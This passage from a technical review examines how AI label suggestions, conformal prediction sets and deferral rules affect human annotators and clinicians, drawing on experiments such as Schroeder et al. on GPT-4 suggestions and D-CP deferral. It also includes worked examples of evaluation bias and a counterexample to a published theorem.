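For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Five people read each excerpt and chose whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". One group worked alone. Three other groups saw labels chosen by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or highlighted options on the form. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston.

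They then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also gave.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

A majority of people working alone left out 60 of every 100 labels that GPT-4 suggested. When the suggestions were on the screen, a majority gave at least 41 more of the 100, or about two thirds of the labels that people would otherwise have left out.

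The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the speakers. Without them, annotators gave the label "Basing decisions on data" to four of 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives for decisions about vaccination. When GPT-4's suggestions appeared as a plain list, annotators gave it to 19 excerpts, and it tied for second place. An appendix lists only 12 excerpts that GPT-4 gave this label, so either annotators began to use it more freely or one of the counts is wrong.

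Annotators on the New York excerpts took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, though some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions said they understood the task better and felt more confident, but they did no better on built-in questions that tested their understanding. The 2022 participants likewise rated prediction sets higher than single labels but were no more accurate with them.

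These results don't show that the labels got worse. The task is subjective, there were no expert labels to compare against, and people working alone agreed with each other only weakly to moderately. GPT-4's suggestions may have helped some annotators apply a complicated list of definitions. GPT-4 may also have applied some labels differently from the crowd and drawn people towards its usage, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

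### Scoring a model against its own suggestions

The influence matters most when researchers use the resulting labels to test the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of right labels that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when scored against labels from people working alone and 0.79 when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its output was the same. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labels were made with its own suggestions.

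For example, suppose model A labels 100 comments and gets 70 right. Reviewers keep the 70 right labels and correct half of the 30 wrong ones. Their final labels are 85% right, with 15 errors copied from model A. If researchers treat these labels as the truth, model A scores 85% instead of 70%, because the 15 copied errors count as correct.

Model B, whose output the reviewers never saw, labels 80 of the same comments correctly. These include ten of the 15 comments on which the reviewers copied an error from model A, so model B appears to be wrong on those ten when it is scored against the reviewers' labels.

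| Model | Real accuracy | Accuracy against the reviewed labels |
|---|---|---|
| A, which made the suggestions | 70% | 85% |
| B, which did not | 80% | 70% |

The worse model appears 15 points better, assuming model B did not make the same mistakes as model A on the other five. More generally, if a model's real accuracy is a and reviewers let through a share s of its errors, its measured accuracy is a + (1 − a)s. If reviewers accept every label, the model scores 100% regardless of its real accuracy.

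The reviewed labels in this example might still be more accurate than labels from people working alone, so a project could reasonably use them as data but still be wrong to use them as a test. Baltay and colleagues' knee X-ray study showed how much reference labels alone can change a result, and in this example the errors in the reviewed labels also favour one model.

Prediction sets would create the same problem for measured coverage. In the 2022 deferral study, when the set omitted the true label, about 93% of answers were wrong labels from the set. Suppose researchers recorded such answers as the true labels for 100 items, and ten of the sets omitted the true label. About nine of those ten sets would then seem to contain it, and measured coverage would be about 99% instead of 90%.

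Calibrating new sets on those labels would reduce real coverage. In the first section's example with nine held-out photographs, the true labels' scores ran from 0.05 to 0.90, and the cut-off for 80% coverage was the eighth score, 0.70. The set for the photograph that scored 0.90 therefore leaves out its true label. Suppose an annotator picks a wrong label from that set, one to which the model gave a probability of 0.50, and the researchers record it as true. The photograph's score drops to 0.50, and the eighth score becomes 0.55. New sets will then leave out every label with a probability below 0.45. Because 0.55 is only the seventh of the nine real scores, real coverage falls to 70% while the researchers still believe it is 80%. Photograph B, whose most probable label had a probability of 0.40, would get an empty set.

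Researchers can avoid both problems by testing and calibrating on items that people labelled without suggestions. This costs more, and agreement often looks worse, but agreement between people who have all seen the same suggestions is weak evidence that their labels are right. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 text fragments, and agreement with the model and between the annotators was 70% to 80%. The researchers then had the annotators label without the model's output, but returned to the checking procedure for another 160 fragments.

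### Students who corrected suggestions

People do correct many suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students to label tweets by their attitude to government measures against the virus, as support, refute, comment or unrelated. Seven students saw no suggestions. Another seven saw one suggested label per tweet from a model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. The last seven began with suggestions from the same model, but in the second round it was also trained on each student's own answers.

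Students accepted 68% to 73% of the suggestions, and the rate did not rise from one round to the next. Many of their corrections made sense. For example, students in the group with the fixed model changed "comment" to "unrelated" 99 times, including for a tweet about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit. The researchers conclude that students could still question the suggestions.

Their accuracy figures can't test that conclusion. On 60 tweets with expert labels, students labeled 71% correctly on their own, 91% with suggestions from the fixed model, and 83% with suggestions from the model that kept learning. But those 60 tweets were among the 200 that the model had learned from, so its suggestions were right on 94% to 97% of them. The results show that correct suggestions help, but they include almost no incorrect suggestions.

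The model correctly labelled about 68% of the expert-labelled tweets held back from training, which is close to the acceptance rate. As with the adoption rates in the 2024 trial, this match doesn't show that the suggestions students rejected were the incorrect ones. This can't be checked on the other tweets because they had no expert labels.

The researchers also excluded one student who had spent less than a second per tweet and accepted nearly every suggestion. Excluding such an annotator is sensible when building a dataset, but it removed the clearest case of over-reliance from the results.

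This study looks more encouraging than the one by Schroeder and colleagues, possibly because of where the suggestions came from. The German model had learned from experts, so students who moved towards its labels generally moved towards expert opinion. GPT-4 worked only from written instructions, and its labels matched the crowd's poorly from the start.

### Clinicians who had to search for a missing label

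A study with longer lists comes closest to testing missed sets. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians and advanced medical students to mark medical terms in patient notes and link each one to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. When a participant marked a term, the system could show ten candidate labels. The participant could pick one or search the whole vocabulary, so the display was lenient.

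Five clinicians saw no candidates, six saw the model's full list, and seven saw a weakened list. The weakened list had the right label removed for a random quarter of the terms that did not directly match a vocabulary entry. Choosing the terms at random avoids a problem with the image experiments, where the candidate sets that lacked the right label mostly belonged to pictures that were also hard for people.

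The table gives recall, the share of terms in the reference that clinicians both marked and labelled correctly.

| Terms | How often the weakened-list group searched | Recall with the weakened list | Recall in the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own list lacked the right label | 82% | 48% | 49% with the full list, 52% with none |
| The researchers removed the right label | 73% | 53% | 76% |

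The list did little or no harm when the model itself missed the right label. Clinicians seemed to know which terms the model handled badly, and they searched for those labels themselves. Recall was 23 points lower when the right label was missing from a list that would normally have included it. This is similar to the estimated losses of roughly 17 to 28 points for the missed sets of 2022 and for the top-10 lists in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

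Most of the loss seems to come from clinicians not searching. They didn't search for about 27% of these terms, and without a search they could not reach the right label. If they would otherwise have been right on 76% of those terms, the missing searches account for about 21 of the 23 points. Some clinicians decided that no matching entry existed. Others chose a related label, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo" when the right entry was "echocardiogram", which is the same kind of mistake as choosing "willow tree" for the forest.

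Levy and colleagues conclude that label recommendations are unlikely to cause significant bias. This conclusion is reasonable for a model whose failures are easy to recognise, since the full list saved time and did not lower recall overall. It is less reassuring for conformal sets, which look equally authoritative with or without the right label. The weakened group also had only seven clinicians, and when a real model makes mistakes, its list may not include alternatives as plausible as those they saw.

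### Labels that reviewers fail to add

In a second stage, the same clinicians worked on notes in which the system had marked many of the terms and filled in their labels. They could accept a suggestion with one click. When a suggested label was wrong, the median clinician accepted it 17% of the time. Ten clinicians accepted "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. Flagging some suggestions as low-confidence made no noticeable difference.

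The larger effect was on terms the system had left unmarked. Clinicians with pre-filled labels marked a median of 58% of the less obvious ones, compared with 74% for those without. Only three clinicians worked without pre-filled labels in this stage, so comparing each clinician with their own earlier work is more convincing. Among similar terms, clinicians who now had pre-filled labels marked 12% fewer on average than before, while the others marked 4% more.

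The clinicians did not notice the change. One clinician, whose share fell from 63% to 37%, said they had "made sure to double check" for parts without annotations. Others thought the suggestions had freed up their attention for the rest of the text.

An annotator who gives each photograph exactly one label can't make this kind of error. It could occur wherever several labels may apply, as with the conversation excerpts, because people may check only the labels shown. A count of in-set errors would not include it. A model trained on these annotations will learn to omit the same terms.

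People working alone miss labels too. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators labeling more than 10,000 texts often found only about half of the cases of a label. That figure exaggerates the problem because it comes from texts chosen for disagreement between people and the model. The model found cases that people had missed, and the researchers limited its influence by hiding its output until annotators had given a first answer.

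### Whether expertise protects people

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 crowdworkers. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. They did this both without help and with GPT-4 suggestions that were right 80% of the time. The table uses results from the version that showed the suggested answer without an explanation.

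| Measure | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors where GPT-4 was wrong, without its answer | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Errors where GPT-4 was wrong, with its answer | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Errors where GPT-4 was right, without its answer | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Errors where GPT-4 was right, with its answer | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Overall accuracy without GPT-4's answer | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Overall accuracy with GPT-4's answer | 70.3% | 74.2% |

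Wrong suggestions raised the tutors' error rate by 14 percentage points and the crowdworkers' by 22. Tutors also gained less from correct suggestions, and neither group matched GPT-4's own 80%. Chen and colleagues describe the tutors as experts who relied on the AI too little and the crowdworkers as novices who relied on it too much.

The tutors resisted the suggestions more than the crowdworkers did, but their accuracy without help was slightly lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

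The published averages also indicate that neither group was more likely to accept right suggestions than wrong ones, assuming the display only ever moved people towards GPT-4's answer. When crowdworkers would otherwise have disagreed with GPT-4, they switched to its answer about 40% of the time if it was right and 47% if it was wrong. Tutors switched less often, at 18% and 30%. Adding written explanations made people follow both right and wrong suggestions more, with no significant change in accuracy.

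Experience appears to help more when it brings skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists a suggested category for each of 50 mammograms. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because these drops are relative to right suggestions rather than to no suggestions, they don't directly measure harm. Very experienced readers rejected wrong suggestions more often than inexperienced readers did, but they still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.

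Skill alone doesn't predict who will follow a wrong label. Among the clinicians with pre-filled labels, one who had scored below average in the earlier stage accepted 8% of the wrong labels, while another who had scored above average accepted 58%. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested emissions figures from company reports. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance more strongly than demographic factors did, and sceptics caught more errors. People also accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged, which takes effort much as searching for an unlisted label does. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect.

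### Doctors who saw ranked diagnoses

Several studies from 2026 gave doctors a ranked list of possible diagnoses. These lists resemble top-k lists more than conformal sets because they have no coverage guarantee.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases in their own words. Some had no help. Others saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The right diagnosis was at the top of the list in 13 cases, lower down in three and missing in four.

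The list helped least, raising accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over working alone, which was not statistically significant. The step-by-step version raised it by 12.2 points. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their answer 63% of the time if its explanation was sound and 80% if the explanation was wrong too. When they saw a single wrong diagnosis instead of a list, the figures were 25% and 31%.

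This fits the results from corrupted photographs, where showing ten wrong labels did about twice as much harm as showing one. The other labels on a list may also make annotators think the top one was chosen through a fair comparison.

The gap between the formats is still hard to interpret. GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in seven cases in the list format but gave a wrong single diagnosis in only five, so the figures don't cover the same cases. They also combine cases where the right diagnosis was lower on the list with cases where it was missing. Among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the list group answered 95.8% correctly, about as well as the group with step-by-step reasoning. So part of the list's disadvantage probably came from worse suggestions.

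Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used a better baseline. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, they saw a list of possible diagnoses that changed as they talked, while in the others the system produced its suggestions but didn't show them. The researchers could then count how often doctors gave the system's wrong diagnosis without having seen it, which is needed to calculate excess in-set error.

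When the system's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time with the list visible and 38.8% with it hidden. The 17-point difference may be due to chance (p = 0.09), and about 70% of the matches would have happened without the list. Doctors still did better overall with the list. They could give up to three final diagnoses, and at least one was right in 74.6% of consultations with the list and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the system.

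In *DiagLink* (2026), physicians saw candidate diagnoses with a likelihood score for each, along with the patient's history and the reasoning behind each candidate. The researchers report no noticeable anchoring. Of 36 candidate diagnoses, 19 were wrong, and physicians trusted these less than the right ones. The system had also given the wrong diagnoses lower scores, so physicians may have used their own judgment or just followed the scores. Following the scores would work well if one of the candidates was right, but would lead physicians to favor a wrong diagnosis if none were.

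## Withholding the set when the model is likely to mislead

A list that lacks the right answer can be worse than no list, so it would help to withhold such lists. Babbar and colleagues try to do this with D-CP, which combines deferral with conformal prediction. In their 2022 experiment, they used D-CP with RAPS scores to produce D-RAPS sets, which led to higher accuracy and fewer in-set errors than ordinary RAPS sets.

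### How D-CP works

1. Train a classifier with one extra output, "defer", beside the ordinary labels. The training data need a true label for each item and a record of whether a person labelled it correctly.
2. Run the classifier on the held-out items and drop every item for which "defer" gets the highest probability.
3. Rescale the label probabilities of the remaining items so that they add up to 1, and compute the conformal cut-off from those items alone.
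4. For a new item, show no set if "defer" gets the highest probability. Otherwise, show the set that the new cut-off produces.

The first step uses a training method by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, which Babbar and colleagues adapt. The classifier is trained to minimise this loss:

loss = −log(probability of the true label) − β × 1(person was right) × log(probability of "defer")

The first term is the ordinary penalty for giving the true label a low probability. The second adds a penalty for giving "defer" a low probability on items the person got right. The outputs must add up to 1, so a higher probability for "defer" leaves less for the labels. The loss is smallest when the classifier defers on items where β times the person's chance of being right exceeds the probability of the most likely label. If a person is right 70% of the time on every image and β is 1, the classifier should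 defer whenever no label reaches 70%. If β is 0.5, it should defer only when no label reaches 35%.

This rule compares a person working alone with a model working alone, but in D-CP a person labels every item, with or without a set. A better rule would compare people's accuracy with and without the set, which would require training data from people who had seen sets.

### What the coverage guarantee applies to

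D-CP's guarantee applies only to items that keep their sets, because deferred items have none. At a 90% target, at least 90% of the remaining sets contain the true label on average.

The second step makes the guarantee valid. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, warns that coverage that holds over all items may fail for items that a rule has selected. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an example from drug discovery. Researchers allowed an overall error rate of 1%, but among the compounds whose sets contained only the label "active", more than 30% of the sets were wrong.

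Jin and Ren show that calibrating on held-out items that pass the same selection rule restores the guarantee, provided that the order of those items doesn't affect the selection. D-CP meets this condition because it applies its rule to each item separately and doesn't change the rule after training. Their result also covers a project with a fixed budget that shows sets only for, say, the 800 items in each batch of 1,000 on which the model is most confident. The project would have to calibrate each batch on the held-out items whose confidence scores exceed that batch's cutoff.

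Some systems use the size of the set to decide when to defer to a person. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, accept the model's answer when the set contains a single label. They send most other items to whichever person has been best at telling the listed labels apart. This avoids training a deferral rule and needs fewer human labels, 840 per person instead of 8,000 in their test on skin images. But the usual coverage guarantee is an average over all sets, so it doesn't apply to the single-label sets alone. If 60% of sets have one label and overall coverage is 90%, all the misses could fall among them, and up to 17% of the automatic answers would be wrong.

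Dropping held-out items also makes coverage vary more from one calibration to the next. Babbar and colleagues calculate that a system deferring on 20% of items needs about 25% more held-out data to match the stability of ordinary conformal prediction, for example 1,250 items instead of 1,000.

### How much the sets shrink

The table gives the average number of labels per set at a 90% coverage target, for the items that kept their sets.

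| Share deferred | CIFAR-100: RAPS | APS | LAC | CIFAR-10H: RAPS | APS | LAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 4.61 | 3.26 | 1.91 | 2.83 | 2.47 |
| 5% | 3.22 | 4.16 | 2.48 | 1.87 | 2.76 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 2.81 | 4.05 | 2.13 | 1.73 | 2.56 | 1.90 |
| 20% | 2.36 | 2.93 | 2.07 | 1.49 | 2.13 | 1.51 |

The average set shrank with every scoring method on both collections. Part of the drop comes from leaving out images with long sets, because the first row averages over all images and the other rows only over the images that were kept. If the deferred fifth of CIFAR-100 had averaged 9.3 labels under RAPS, leaving it out would lower the average from 3.75 to 2.36 without any other set changing. Individual sets can shrink too. The cockroach picture's set went from five labels to one.

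### The theorem and a counterexample

Babbar and colleagues also try to prove that D-CP reduces the number of wrong labels. Their theorem covers scores that rise with the model's probability, such as LAC's. They assume that the model's average loss is no higher on the kept items than on all items, and conclude that the kept items' sets contain fewer wrong labels on average.

The proof depends on the threshold, the lowest probability a label needs to enter a set. According to the proof, a lower loss means a higher average probability for the true label, a higher average means a higher threshold, and a higher threshold lets in fewer wrong labels. The step from the average to the threshold is a mistake because, at a 10% error rate, the threshold is roughly the 10th percentile of the true labels' probabilities, which can fall while the average rises.

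Suppose the held-out data consist of 20 items:

| Items | Probability of the true label | Highest probability of a wrong label | Deferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | No |
| 12 | 0.5 | Below 0.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |

Deferring the 12 items lowers the average log loss from 0.57 to 0.38, so the theorem's assumption holds. The average probability of the true label also rises, from 0.62 to 0.80.

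But the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.1. With all 20 items, a threshold of 0.5 misses one true label in 20, which is within the 10% limit. With the eight kept items, it would miss one in eight, or 12.5%, so the threshold has to drop until it includes the true label with a probability of 0.1. (The adjustment for small samples in the first section's recipe would put every label in the set when there are only eight items. With ten times as many items of each kind, the recipe gives exactly these two thresholds.)

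At the old threshold, the only wrong label in any set has a probability of 0.9, so the average is 1/20, or 0.05 wrong labels per set. At the new threshold, each of the eight kept sets contains one wrong label, so the average is 1.

This could easily happen in practice. A rule that defers whenever no label reaches 0.7 would defer exactly these 12 items but keep the item that the model gets badly wrong, because the model is as confident about that item as about the seven it gets right.

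Two further conditions repair the theorem:

- At the old threshold, fewer than 10% of the kept items' sets miss the true label. The threshold then cannot fall, so no kept item's set grows. This is certain if the rule defers items with missed sets at least as often as other items. In the counterexample, the rule deferred 12 of the 19 other items but not the one with a missed set.
- At the old threshold, the deferred items' sets have at least as many wrong labels on average as the kept items' sets. Otherwise, deferral could remove the shortest sets and raise the average for the rest.

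A project can check both conditions on held-out data. The artificial example that Babbar and colleagues use to motivate D-CP meets the first condition automatically, because it defers the 15% of items whose true labels have the lowest probabilities. They acknowledge that this is impossible for new items, whose true labels are unknown. Because of the error in the proof, a new project can't assume its own sets will shrink, though the error doesn't undermine the measured set sizes.

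### What people do when the model defers

Simulations of deferral usually assume that people label a deferred item exactly as they would without a model. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with 198 online participants. Each participant judged whether 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80, but participants were told this for only 40 of them. They also saw what the model would have predicted for half of those 40 photographs and half of the other 40.

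| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% right | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% right | about 59% |

(The two approximate figures are calculated from the published averages.)

Telling participants that the model had deferred helped, but showing them its prediction hurt. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that participants concentrated harder when they learned that an image was difficult. Participants saw flagged and unflagged images in the same session, so they may also have shifted effort from the unflagged images to the flagged ones. If so, the gain could shrink in a project where annotators see only deferred images.

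When people didn't know that the model had deferred, seeing a wrong prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while seeing a right one raised it by only 5.1. They already tended to agree with the model on images it got right, which left less room for improvement. When they knew about the deferral as well as the prediction, wrong predictions didn't push their accuracy below chance.

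The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on half of them, which exaggerates the harm. Across all the deferred images in their test data, the model was right 57.7% of the time. At that rate, the same two effects would give an average loss of about 0.7 points instead of 1.8, and the predictions would help if more than 63% of them were right. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern will hold for other datasets and for people with more expertise.

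The message in the 2022 deferral study also told participants that the classifier was unsure, so some of D-RAPS's advantage on deferred images may have come from the message. An effect of 3.5 points, as in the wildlife study, would explain only a small part of that advantage, estimated at 17 to 21 points.

Telling people that a model is deferring to them can also make them do worse. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have any combination of three common causes. The clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that rated the likelihood of each cause. For one group, the AI withheld its wrong ratings and a few right ones, and showed "the model defers to you" instead.

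| On the ratings the system would withhold | No AI | Wrong ratings shown | Ratings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the ratings prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing rating as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions that still had ratings. Tiredness could have contributed, since everyone completed the cases without AI first, but it doesn't easily explain why only missed treatments remained high.

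For an image with a single label, D-CP withholds the whole set, so the wildlife study is the closer comparison. The clinical study matters more for tasks where several labels can apply. It is consistent with Levy and colleagues' finding that clinicians overlooked terms the system had left unmarked.

### How deferral changes the mix of items

A deferral rule also affects which items people see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. The rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred on about a tenth of all images, they deferred on 38% to 48% of the images in that class. The researchers also removed training examples of one class from a set of galaxy photographs. With two of the methods, that class's share of the deferred images then rose from about half to about 90%.

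They then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. Participants knew that an AI had deferred on the images, but they saw no predictions and got no feedback. The researchers varied only the mix.

| Mix of galaxies | Smooth galaxies labelled correctly | Non-smooth galaxies labelled correctly | All galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | about 86% | 65% |
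| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever class was more common. In airport screening, by contrast, staff tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and adjusted their answers to match, as students do when they doubt a run of identical answers in a multiple-choice test.

The totals support this. In the group whose galaxies were 90% smooth, the accuracies imply that people answered "smooth" only 57% of the time, compared with 67% if they had judged each galaxy as the balanced group did. In the group with mostly non-smooth galaxies, the corresponding figures for "non-smooth" are 61% and 73%. Another possible explanation is that people compared each galaxy with the ones they had just seen, so that a faint spiral stood out more after a run of smooth ones.

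The researchers' other evidence for the exam explanation is weaker. In the uneven groups, when people switched answers after a long run of identical ones, the new answer was more often wrong. But this would happen even if they judged every galaxy independently. Where 90% of galaxies are smooth, long runs are more often runs of "smooth", so a switch after a long run is usually to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong. Given the accuracies in the table, if answers were independent, a switch would be correct 64% of the time after a run of one and 43% after a run of five.

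The danger is smaller for D-CP than for systems that send people only the deferred items, because D-CP's annotators label the kept items as well. They see the natural mix of classes if a project shows them deferred and kept items together. Putting the deferred items in a separate batch could recreate the conditions of the galaxy study, particularly in a task with two classes, one of them rare. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven, but they didn't test this.

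### What withholding costs

Deferred items are often the hardest ones, and annotators have to label them without help. The simulations by Babbar and colleagues understate this problem. They report 72.25% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the model labels the kept images and a simulated person labels the deferred fifth. To reach that figure, the simulated person must get about 69% of the deferred images right, roughly what real people scored on randomly chosen images. In the 2022 study, real participants got only about 28% right on the three hand-picked deferred images.

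Withholding a set helps only if the set would have done more harm than good, which can be hard to tell. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the model did badly on both groups of hard, corrupted photographs. Withholding the RAPS sets would have lowered accuracy by about 21 points in the group where they averaged 30 labels, but would have made no difference in the group where they averaged 91. This suggests that set length may be a better signal for deferral than the probability of the top label.

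D-CP also doesn't reduce the share of displayed sets that miss the true label. Recomputing the threshold brings coverage on the kept items back to the target, so with a 90% target, about one displayed set in ten still misses the true label. Suppose ordinary sets for 100 items include ten that miss the true label, and a good deferral rule withholds 20 sets, including seven of those ten. As in the earlier example, assume a set raises accuracy by 10 points when it contains the true label and lowers it by 20 points when it doesn't.

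| Policy | Sets shown | Missed sets shown | Extra right answers per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show every set | 100 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Defer on 20 items and keep the old threshold | 80 | 3 | 7.1 |
| Defer on 20 items and recompute the threshold | 80 | 8 | 5.6, plus any gain from smaller sets |

Recomputing the threshold shortens the sets but creates five new missed sets. To offset these, the shorter sets would have to raise accuracy by about two more points on the 72 items whose sets contain the true label. The 2022 study found a seven-point difference on such images, which would be more than enough, but those images were selected because D-CP shortened their sets. A project whose main aim is to avoid in-set errors on missed sets could defer and keep the old threshold, provided it checks coverage on the kept items.

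Deferral also discards any useful information in the model's output. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the model uses one feature of each case and an expert uses another. Each alone is right half the time, so dividing the cases between them also gives the right answer half the time, however they are divided. A predictor that uses both features does better. Similarly, a set that often omits the true label may still be useful to an annotator who knows how unreliable it is.

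A system can also offer something between showing the set and withholding it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes work by Buçinca and colleagues on a system that chooses among no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, and advice on request. For a doubtful item, a labelling system could ask for a first answer and then let the annotator open the set, with a warning about its miss rate. Annotators who recognised the forest could ignore the set, while those with no idea could still use it.

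## Choosing which labels to show and whether annotators may leave the set

A project that shows a set has to decide how many labels to put in it. Annotators choose more accurately from a shorter set, but a shorter set omits the right label more often. Most experiments so far have fixed coverage in advance, often at 90% or 95%. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead looks for the coverage level at which annotators give the most right answers.

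### The coverage level that helps most

Their system uses a strict display, so annotators always answer wrongly when the set omits the true label. Overall accuracy therefore equals coverage times the annotator's accuracy on sets that contain the true label. The table shows how these two factors might change together in an invented task.

| Coverage | Right answers when the set contains the true label | Right answers overall |
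|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 81.2% |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 96% | 86.4% |
| 80% | 99% | 79.2% |

Lowering coverage from 95% to 90% means five more sets in every hundred omit the true label, but the shorter sets help annotators more than these omissions hurt them. Lowering it to 80% does far more harm than good, because annotators already do well on sets that contain the true label and so have little to gain from shorter ones.

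In simulations by Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, more accurate annotators did best with higher coverage and longer sets. These annotators need less help narrowing down the labels, and it hurts them more when the set omits a correct label they would have chosen on their own.

The researchers estimate the middle column before anyone has used the system. They start from a confusion matrix, which records how often people working alone give each answer for each true label, and assume that when a set removes some answers, the others keep their relative proportions. Suppose people who see a forest answer "forest" 60% of the time, "willow tree" 30%, "snake" 5% and "lizard" 5%. With the set {willow tree, forest}, they should be right 60/90 of the time, or 67%. Adding lizard lowers this to 60/95, or 63%. For every possible cut-off, the researchers average these estimates over a calibration batch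 of items with known labels. A batch of 1,000 items allows only 1,000 different cut-offs, so a computer can try them all.

Choosing the level this way invalidates the usual coverage guarantee, which holds only if the level does not depend on the calibration data. The researchers instead rely on a guarantee that coverage will be close to the target with high probability if the calibration batch is large enough.

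On the everyday images of CIFAR-10H, people alone were right 94.7% of the time and the best of three classifiers 96.4%. A simulated annotator with strict sets from that classifier reached 99.0%, compared with 98.0% for the best top-k list. But no real annotators used the sets, and the choice model leaves out much of the bias towards wrong labels because it assumes that people whose first choice isn't listed spread their answers over all the listed labels, including the right one.

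Straitouri and colleagues also simulated a harsher case, in which all of those answers go to wrong labels in the set. In the forest example, "forest" would stay at 60% with the two-label set and "willow tree" would rise from 30% to 40%. A set then helps only if it contains the true label and nothing else. The simulated annotators on CIFAR-10H still gained, because accurate classifiers produce many such sets. A weaker classifier would produce fewer of them.

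### Finding the level from people's answers

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez replaced the simulated annotators with real ones. Their 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted photographs, each from one of 16 categories, such as bear, bottle or bicycle. The classifier was right on 84.8% of the photographs and people working alone on 76.0%. The researchers paired every photograph with every set that the classifier could produce at any coverage level, and collected about ten answers for each of the 19,200 pairs. This let them work out how accurate people were at every level.

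An ordinary project would have to try different levels on its annotators, and it would lose right answers whenever it tried a poor level. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduce this loss with an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity. It says that an annotator who picks the true label from a set would also have picked it from any shorter set that still contained it, so one who fails to pick it from a set that contains it would also have failed with any longer set.

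Each answer then reveals what would have happened at other levels. The photographs from the first section show how:

- An annotator who answers "forest" for photograph B with the 90% set would also have been right with the 80% set, which is shorter and still lists forest.
- An annotator who answers "willow tree" for photograph B with the 80% set would also have been wrong with the 90% set.
- An annotator who sees the 80% set for photograph C must be wrong, because the set omits forest. The same is true at every lower level, whose sets also omit it unless they are empty.

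The search begins at the middle level, so that each answer settles about half of the levels still in question. The experiment had 120 levels, one for each calibration photograph, and about seven answers were enough to get a result for all of them, while an ordinary search would need 120. After each round, the method calculates the average accuracy at every level with a margin of error and drops any level that is clearly worse than another. With m levels and a plan for T answers, the expected number of right answers lost after t answers grows no faster than √(t log m log T), compared with √(t m log T) for an ordinary search.

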